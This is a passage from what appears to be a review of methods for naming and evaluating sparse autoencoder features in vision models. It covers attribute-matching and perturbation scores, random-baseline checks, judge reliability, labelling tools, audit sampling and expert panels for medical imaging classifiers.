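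The program builds such a group one feature at a time. It chooses A first, then removes images 1 and 2 from the images still to be explained. B is then the best choice for images 3 and 4. After each addition, the program recalculates F1 for the whole group, and it stops when F1 no longer rises or the group has three features. Klotz and colleagues recommend giving precision more weight than recall when choosing a feature, because other features can cover the images it misses, but nothing can remove a false "yes" from the group.

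Removing the images that are already explained raises the scores considerably. For one type of SAE on COCO, groups of up to ten features built this way scored 0.34 with 256 features to choose from and 0.40 with 2,048, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. Taking the ten features with the best individual F1 gave only 0.08 and 0.16, because those features often activated on the same images and each added its own mistakes.

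The overall matching score averages F1 over all attributes:

MATCHScore = (1/A) Σ F1(attribute a, features matched to a joined by "or")

A high score shows that the SAE contains the information in the annotations, but it does not mean that the attribute is a good name for each feature in the group. For example, "striped belly" is too broad a name for a feature that misses half of the striped bellies. With a limit of 20 features per group, half of the CUB attributes needed no more than five, and a few needed over ten. Klotz and colleagues doubt that an SAE has properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

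The annotations also limit the score. CUB has labels for the colour of a bird's breast but none for the bird's shadow, so a feature for shadows would match no label, however clear it is to a person.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute because it responds to something that usually appears with that attribute. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of images that should differ in only one annotated property. In 2,933 pairs of bird images, the editor replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast pattern with a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed every object of one type, such as umbrellas.

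If the features matched to "spotted breast" really represent spots, at least one should become active when the spots appear. For each pair, the response is

δ = (1 if any matched feature is active after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if any was active before, otherwise 0)

The response is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δadd for the added attributes and Δrem for the removed ones. The perturbation score is

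TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose that in 100 pairs, the features for the added attribute switch on 40 times and off 5 times, so Δadd is 0.35. The features for the removed attribute switch off 30 times and on 10 times, so Δrem is −0.20. The score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. Scores from the two datasets aren't comparable, because the maximum is 2 for the bird images but only 1 for the everyday scenes, where nothing is added.

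The edits needed a lot of checking. An automatic classifier flagged doubtful pairs, and people reviewed them. In a blind check of 150 bird pairs it had not flagged, people rejected 10.7%, so about one in ten of the unflagged bird pairs may still contain an error. For the everyday scenes, people rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because the editor had not removed the object completely. They therefore reviewed every pair that stayed in the dataset.

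Features matched to attributes that the editor was not supposed to change should stay the same, but they switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but an unwanted change in one case out of five is a lot for naming a single feature from a few pairs. The overall score is less affected, because unwanted changes in opposite directions cancel out.

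### Why larger dictionaries match better but respond worse

Researchers call the full set of an SAE's features its dictionary. Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, and larger ones often matched the annotations better, partly by luck. If a random feature had a 1% chance of matching an attribute fairly well, a dictionary of 128 features would contain about one match, and a dictionary of 4,096 about 41. Untrained SAEs also got higher matching scores as they grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score.

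The remaining improvement may come from very specific features. Suppose a large dictionary has separate features for three species of sparrow with striped breasts. Combining them with "or" matches "striped breast" well, because most of the striped birds in the photographs belong to those species. But if the editor paints stripes on a gull, the sparrow features may all stay inactive. A smaller dictionary might have only one general feature for stripes, which would match the photographs less exactly but would become active for the painted gull. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their results for TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds. The matching score rose up to a dictionary size of 2,048, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply.

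The pattern has several exceptions. On everyday scenes, the perturbation score of Matryoshka SAEs kept rising up to 2,048 features. On birds, the score of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, stayed fairly stable. The declines were generally milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. With DINOv2, Matryoshka SAEs for birds responded best at the largest sizes.

The matching and perturbation scores correlated positively on birds across all types and sizes. On everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when features were combined and negative when each category had only one feature. A good match to annotations is therefore not enough to show that a feature represents the annotated property.

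Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. That advice comes from fairly small datasets and from SAEs with one activation vector per image, so it may not suit an SAE trained on patches from millions of photographs.

### Comparing trained features with random ones

The same study compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using CLIP as the vision model. In both cases, the matching score fell clearly and the perturbation score fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. Another score, based on a predictor trained to connect features with attributes, separated the trained SAEs from the others on everyday scenes but not on birds. A measure of whether similar images remain neighbours after passing through the SAE was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

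An untrained SAE can preserve neighbours without having learned anything, because multiplying activations by random numbers tends to keep similar images close together. For the same reason, images that activate a random direction may resemble one another, which would raise that direction's monosemanticity score. Klotz and colleagues use human labels and controlled edits, which come from outside the model. They also allow only three features per attribute and fit no weights, so random features have fewer ways to match an attribute by chance. The predictor-based score uses labels too, but training a predictor can extract some information even from random features, which may explain why the score failed on birds.

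Most of the other checks with random features concern language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. In their main comparison, the best of these restricted SAEs almost matched a fully trained one:

| Test | Best restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
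| Telling from a description whether a text activates the feature | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a labelled property from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result for descriptions is less damaging than it looks. The restricted SAE that did best kept its decoder directions close to random ones, but its encoder was free to learn. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and those texts are what a description describes. Even the decoder directions had some freedom, because they only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For example, 0.8 times the random direction plus 0.6 times a meaningful direction at right angles to it would meet this requirement and have a similarity of 0.6 with the meaningful direction.

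Fixing the encoder at random values is a stricter test, and only about 30% of the features then had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues also found that full training did better, by a statistically significant margin, in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting properties and 20 of 30 on changing facts. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

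Their only check on a vision model was to look at images that activate trained and random features in four layers of CLIP, without scoring them. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and trained features were not always clearly different from random ones.

One can also randomise the model under study instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained models. A random language model still receives real text, so its activations can reflect individual words, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. A vision model with random weights could similarly have features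 that respond to brightness or colour in the images. The names for those features could be correct and score well even though the model had learned nothing.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, reply that they designed their measures to compare SAEs trained on the same model, not a trained model with a random one. In their own test on a language model, SAEs for the trained version scored only slightly higher for descriptions but did clearly better on most measures that use labels. SAEs for the random version did better on one of those measures.

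A simple check for vision models is to run the same naming procedure on an untrained SAE of the same size. If the untrained SAE's names score 0.60 on average and the trained SAE's names score 0.65, most of the score does not come from training. The comparison should use several random initialisations, since a gap of 0.05 might disappear with a different one.

### Three reasons for a low score

A low score can mean that the name is wrong, that the feature has no simple meaning, or that the judge can't recognise the named concept. Chiaburu and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate these causes, because errors by the captioner or the language model also lower the score.

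Klotz and colleagues show examples of all three problems:

- The features matched to "orange upperparts" had four highly activating images, of which three showed birds with orange underparts. The features seem to represent orange plumage, so the name is wrong but easy to correct.
- In the larger SAE, the feature matched to "horse" was also highly active on an image with a bench and one with a dog. The feature itself appears to mix several things, so a better word for horses would not help.
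- For "striped breast", the images fitted the name, but the annotation for one of them was clearly wrong. Here the annotations act as the judge, and they lowered the score of a good name.

Chiaburu and colleagues found another example of a weak judge in their user study. Most participants correctly identified branches and water, but their predictions scored only 0.51 and 0.63 on average, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. Recognising a concept was evidently easier than estimating how active the feature would be in each square. Anyone who saw only the score of 0.51 might have thought people didn't understand the feature.

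Before blaming a low score on the name or the feature, it makes sense to check the VLM judge on concepts that people have already annotated. These concepts should be about as difficult as the ones under test, because a VLM that reliably finds eyeglasses may still fail to recognise weakly stained tissue.

If the judge passes, researchers can leave out the name and show people or a VLM example images instead, as Laina and colleagues did in their recognition test. The results can then be read like this:

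| Known concepts | New images sorted from examples | New images sorted from the name | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Not informative | Not informative | The judge |
| Good | Good | Poor | The name |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The feature |

A poor result from examples does not prove that a feature is meaningless. The feature may be polysemantic, or the examples may come only from its strongest activations. Researchers should first try new examples and a separate name for each group of similar images, and list the feature as uninterpretable for now only if neither helps.

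Another option is to fix the meaning of some features during training. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains some features on VLM labels and segmentation masks, and leaves others free to discover anything else. The supervised features already have names, although label errors can make those names inaccurate. The free features still need to be named in the usual way.

### Can an imperfect score still rank names?

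Defenders of automatic scores can reply that an inaccurate score is still useful if it ranks the candidate names correctly. Choosing between "dog" and "poodle", for example, only requires the better name to score higher. If a judge overlooks a fifth of the images that show a concept, every name scores lower, but the best name may still come first.

The best evidence for this reply is a user study by Pach and colleagues, which ranked features rather than names. On an online platform, 71 people answered 1,000 questions, with three responses collected for each. For each question, participants saw the highly activating images of two features and chose the set that was more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the monosemanticity score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two features' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1, where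 guessing would give 50%.

Only large differences in this score are therefore informative. But people were judging something close to what the score measures, since similar images look more focused. A feature for stripes could be active on zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings. Its images would look varied and its score would probably be low, even though "stripes" might be a perfect name for it.

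GIFT's results on CLEVR also offer some support, because the causal scores ranked the true rule first whenever it was among the candidates, even though many of the edits failed.

Other evidence counts against the reply. Chiaburu and colleagues compared SAE features with the original neurons in four layers of DINOv2. The neurons ranked higher on the monosemanticity score in every layer, while the SAE features ranked higher on the simulation score, though in one layer by a tiny margin. At least one of these rankings must be a poor guide to interpretability. The formula for the monosemanticity score is a likely source of the error, because neurons are active on far more images than sparse features are. The neighbour measure's ranking was even more clearly wrong, since it favoured an untrained SAE. Scores can also be noisy, as van der Ben and colleagues found with the detection scores of individual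 text features.

The scores' ability to choose between similar names, such as "cup" and "coffee mug", is still mostly untested. None of these studies took many vision features with known meanings, collected several plausible names for each, and counted how often the score ranked the right name first. The validation by Meissen and colleagues comes closest, but it reports average scores for sets of names, not the ranking for each concept.

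Researchers can reduce the noise by testing all the names for a feature on the same images. Suppose two names are tested on 200 images, and on 180 of them the judge is either right with both names or wrong with both. On the other 20, the judge is right with the first name 13 times and with the second 7 times, so the first is 3 percentage points better overall. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time, so the result doesn't justify discarding the second name. With four times as many images and the same proportions, the split would be 52 to 28, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

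If the judge recognises one concept better than another, the wrong name can score higher however many images are tested. Suppose a feature is active on the shadows of dogs, and the test has 100 active and 100 inactive images, 20 of which show dogs without shadows. For the name "dog", the judge says yes to all the active images and to those 20, so it is right 90% of the time. For "shadow of a dog", it misses 30 faint shadows and reports 5 that aren't there, so it is right only 82.5% of the time. A person can catch this error by labelling a few dozen of the images for both names and checking the judge's accuracy on each name.

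## Dividing the work between people and machines

Checking the judge on every name would mean labelling 40 images for each of 8,192 features, which would take about 182 hours even at two seconds an image. Naming the features by hand would take 273 hours. Most research groups cannot spend that long on one layer of one model, so they have to choose which features a person looks at.

### Starting with features that affect the output

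Someone who wants to explain a classifier's answers can skip the features that hardly influence them. Bender and colleagues rank features by how often turning each one up or down reverses an answer. Schrodi and colleagues instead built the selection into their classifier, which calculates a value for each concept:

g = max(0, s − o)

Here s is the similarity between the image's activation and the concept's direction, and o is an offset that the classifier learns. If s is below o, g is zero and the concept does not affect the decision. Training penalises the classifier for keeping concepts in the decision. On ImageNet, an average of 21 of the 3,000 concepts remained for each image, and accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% for a version that used nearly all of them. The reduction was smaller for bird species, where 81 of 200 concepts remained.

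At two minutes each, naming 21 concepts takes 42 minutes, which is reasonable for investigating one misclassified photograph. But the classifier uses other concepts for other photographs, so explaining the whole classifier could require naming many more. Researchers could count how often each concept passes its offset across the dataset and name the most frequent ones first.

Any such ranking depends on the images used to produce it. A feature for tree shadows will seem unimportant if all the photos were taken on cloudy days. Low-ranked features may therefore need to be reconsidered if the classifier is used in new conditions.

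### Testing features against random directions

A ranking of concepts doesn't show where to stop. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) borrows a solution from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes for relevance to a disease and expect almost all to be irrelevant.

For each candidate direction, they calculate a TCAV score for one class. The p-value is the fraction of random directions that score at least as high. With a fixed cut-off of 0.05, about 410 of 8,192 irrelevant features would pass by chance, and naming them would waste nearly 14 hours. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses a stricter cut-off:

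1. Sort the J p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the j-th smallest with jα/J, where α is the acceptable share of false discoveries.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and accept that feature and all those before it.

Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.020, 0.038 and 0.070, with the other five above 0.2. For α = 0.10, the first five limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first four features pass. The fifth fails, although it would have passed a fixed cut-off of 0.10.

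Janik and Sankaran also draw their candidates at random, which is a problem because random candidates will rarely stand out from other random directions. The procedure should therefore find almost nothing. It makes more sense for features that an SAE or another algorithm has already discovered.

Janik and Sankaran's experiment used a variant that treats most of the candidate directions as irrelevant and flags the outliers. It involved 2,000 points in a square, a network with 20 hidden units, and three classes: a small circle in the middle, the area above and the area below. For the upper and lower classes, most of the flagged directions were vertical, which is correct because a horizontal line separates most of the two areas. Janik and Sankaran also built an interactive map of an image classifier's activations, on which a user turns an arrow to explore directions. The map reduces 190,608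 numbers per image to two, the first of which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. They did not test either tool on users, so nobody knows how much naming time the tools would save.

### Predicting whether people will understand a feature

A feature can be important to a class even if no one can understand it. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) try to predict whether people can understand a feature by automating the test that Borowski and colleagues gave to participants. Their program uses the same active and inactive examples that a participant would see to estimate the probability of choosing correctly between the two new images.

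To compare images, it uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. For each new image, the program calculates

Δ = average similarity to the active examples − average similarity to the inactive examples

If Δ₁ belongs to the new active image and Δ₂ to the inactive one, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ₁ − Δ₂) / α))

Suppose the active image has an average similarity of 0.60 to the active examples and 0.40 to the inactive ones, so Δ₁ = 0.20. If the other image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, then Δ₂ = −0.10. With α = 0.16, as in the study, p is 0.87. This calculation divides by α. The published formula multiplies by α, but then no score could exceed about 0.66, and the study includes scores of 0.99. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such questions.

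Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human answers from the 2023 study, in which about 30 people judged each unit. The correlation across units was 0.80. Because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a unit's difficulty, even a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.82. A simple measure of how rarely a unit is active had not predicted people's success.

They then used the MIS to choose units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 people. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the predictions were made before people were tested.

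The score is also cheap to compute. Testing 767 units in the 2023 study cost at least $12,000, whereas the program scored more than 70 million units from 835 models. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing that many units with human participants would cost over a billion dollars.

However, dropping every feature with a low MIS would be a mistake. ResNet-50's average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then fell as the classifier became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns to detect simple features, such as colours, and later replaces these detectors with more complex ones. The features that are hardest to understand may therefore be important to the classifier. The score also covers only the images that activate a feature most and least, as does the easy version of the human test.

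It makes sense to combine the MIS with a measure of effect. A feature with a low score can stay unnamed unless its effect is large, in which case it deserves a person's time. Features with higher scores can get an automatic name and a quick check. Agreement between two automatic names can help sort them further.

Reviewing similar features together can also reduce human labour. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) turns each feature's example images into vectors and computes measures of how clear the feature is, whether it has several meanings, how similar it is to other features and how redundant the whole set is. A person can then look at similar features side by side and decide once whether they need one name or two.

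### Labelling a few patches and letting a model label the rest

A person's answer normally applies only to the images on the screen. In *ConceptExtract*, an interactive tool, a small model learns from a few such answers and applies them to thousands of other image patches. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, describe how it works:

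1. The program cuts the images into patches, computes their activations, and lays them out so that similar patches are close together. It can also mark the patches on which the main model made mistakes.
2. The user notices a possible concept, such as orange and black stripes, and marks four or five patches that show it and as many that don't.
3. A small network learns to recognise the concept from the activations, which takes about 50 seconds on an older graphics card, and gives every patch a confidence score from 0 to 1.
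4. The user looks for patches that the network got wrong despite high confidence, labels some of them, and trains it again.

The researchers tested the tool on 2,533 patches from road scenes with obstacles. Over four rounds, the network received 22 positive and 22 negative examples. For "standard objects", an easy concept, about 80 of the 100 patches with the highest confidence were correct. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the labelling covered about 3% of the data. The network did better when a person chose the examples than when the program selected the patches with the least certain predictions for labelling.

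For "bobby cars", toy cars that children ride on, the same number of labels worked badly, and so did labelling everything, which left fewer than half of the top patches correct beyond the first 50. The cause was mainly the activations. About 70% of the top 50 patches were correct when the researchers used activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, compared with about 40% when they used the road model's. If a few dozen good labels don't spread to the right patches, the model under study may not represent the concept clearly, and more labelling is unlikely to help.

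The study measured savings in labels but not in hours. It did not include a comparison with sorting the patches by hand, and finding good examples on the map also takes time. The only outside feedback came from one computer vision expert, who watched a demonstration and liked it.

The tool led to a useful correction. A user noticed that the road model sometimes missed objects in the shadow of a tree, trained a "shadow" concept to check, and found that this happened often. After the researchers added artificial shadows to the training images, the overlap between predicted and true objects rose from 50.6% to 53.1%.

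*ConceptExtract* starts with a concept that a person noticed, but its labels could also help to name discovered features. Once the small network has labelled every patch for "shadow", a program can compare those labels with all 8,192 SAE features and find the ones that match. This would require no labels from the user beyond the original 44. A person would still need to check the matches, because some of the network's labels will be wrong.

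### Auditing a random sample

No one has to check every name to find out how many are right. If a person checks n randomly chosen names and finds a fraction p correct, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If people check a random sample of 400 feature names, the 95% margin of error for the share that are correct is 4.9 percentage points if half are correct and 2.9 if 90% are. The size of the catalogue hardly affects this margin, so 400 names are enough for 8,000 features or 80,000. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 13 hours.

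The sample must be random, because an auditor who browses the catalogue will probably stop at striking pictures, which tend to have good names. Researchers should also decide which groups they want separate figures for. If only 80 of the 400 names belong to features that people named by hand, the margin of error for that group is up to 11 percentage points.

Mistakes by the auditor can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose 90% of the names are right, and the auditor misjudges 13% of both the right and the wrong names, the error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured for single images. The auditor will accept 0.90 × 0.87 + 0.10 × 0.13, or about 80%, of the names. That is about 10 percentage points too low, and a larger sample would reduce the random error but not this bias. To measure the auditor's error rate, researchers can mix in names whose correctness they know, including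 some that they have swapped between features.

An audit also doesn't show which of the remaining names are wrong. If 90% of 4,587 automatic names are correct, about 459 errors remain in the catalogue. That may be acceptable for a search tool, where users see the images anyway, but it is too many if engineers plan to use the names to decide which features to remove from a classifier.

### A budget for 8,192 features

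The following budget shows how far these methods could reduce the 273 hours. All its rates are assumptions: 30% of the features have too little effect to be worth naming, 80% of the rest get an automatic name that a person can check in 15 seconds, and a person names the other 20% in two minutes each.

| Group | Features | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unnamed | 2,458 | None | 0 |
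| Automatic name, checked by a person | 4,587 | 15 seconds | 19 |
| Named by hand | 1,147 | 2 minutes | 38 |
| Total | 8,192 | | 57 |

An audit of 400 names brings the total to about 71 hours, roughly a quarter of the original estimate.

Fifteen seconds is plausible for a yes-or-no answer, since the annotators for MILAN wrote a whole description in about 30 seconds. The assumption that every automatic name passes is more doubtful. In the study by Bau and colleagues, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the network's fifth layer. If people reject 29% of the names here, another 1,330 features need two minutes each, and the total before the audit rises from 57 to about 102 hours.

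Better automatic names save more time than faster checks. If 90% of the remaining features got a usable name instead of 80%, the total would fall from 57 to 41 hours. Cutting each check from 15 seconds to 10 would save only about six hours, and hurried people would probably miss more mistakes.

### When naming takes a specialist

The budget assumes that whoever looks at the images knows the right word. An annotator without medical training may see that the edge of an eyelid has become paler but not know what that could mean. A VLM may have learned the medical terms but still fail to recognise a faint sign in an image.

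Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, gave this work to a panel. They trained StylEx, which redraws an image with one attribute changed at a time, for eight classifiers of external eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Doctors can do some of the classifiers' tasks from the same images, such as spotting a cataract, but not others, such as recognising smokers from their retinas.

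A program selected the attributes that most often changed the classifier's predicted probability by more than 0.15. A panel that included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist then interpreted them. The specialist, an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a radiologist for the X-rays, suggested what the visible change was. The whole panel then discussed why it might help the classifier, looked for signs of bias, and listed ideas for further research.

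Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged left side of the heart. Finding them was a useful check, because a method that missed them would be hard to trust on less familiar tasks.

Other attributes were easy to name but took more knowledge to interpret. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The panel knew that low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and concluded that the classifier had probably picked up on sex and age. In another case, a pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, which was surprising because both become more common with age. The panel's explanation depended on knowing where the photographs came from, which the images could not show. The screening programme that supplied them refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the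 panel reasoned that the older patients who remain are relatively healthy.

The panel could not fully explain every attribute it named. In chest X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel considered the use of portable X-ray machines and curvature of the spine, but either explanation would normally imply the opposite effect. An unusual mix of patients in the dataset might account for the result. Lang and colleagues also found an unstated number of changes that were clearly visible in the animations but the experts could not describe or explain.

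The study is weak evidence about how reliable expert names are. The panel worked towards a consensus, so the study did not measure how often specialists would independently choose the same name. Six of the paper's authors took part in the sessions, including some who had built the models. The paper also describes a simple attribute inconsistently, linking abnormal X-rays to underexposure in its summary and to overexposure in its results section. Having a second specialist name the attributes without hearing the discussion would expose such problems with little extra work.

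Biologists had less success with a model trained on tens of thousands of images of gastruloids, clusters of human stem cells that imitate part of an embryo's early development. In *Heterogeneous patterning behavior emerges from human stem cell-based embryo model*, they generated seven images for each of the model's features, increasing the feature's value from low to high, and inspected them by eye. They could not readily interpret most features. One of the few clear ones seemed to represent the size of a central region marked by the protein SOX2. Another represented the gastruloid's horizontal position in the picture, which probably reflects how someone took the photograph rather than any biology. The researchers suggest that some of the other features capture differences in brightness or structure too subtle for people to see. Measuring the changes, as Wehrheim and colleagues did for dogs,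 might identify some of these differences.

Expert panels take too much time for long lists. If six people spend ten minutes on each attribute, each one takes an hour of their combined time, so the 1,147 features in the hand-naming group would take 1,147 hours. It would be better for a VLM or an ordinary annotator to first describe each change in plain words, such as "the edge of the eyelid becomes paler". One specialist could then replace these descriptions with the correct terms where possible. The panel would review only the few attributes that strongly affect the output and have no obvious medical explanation.
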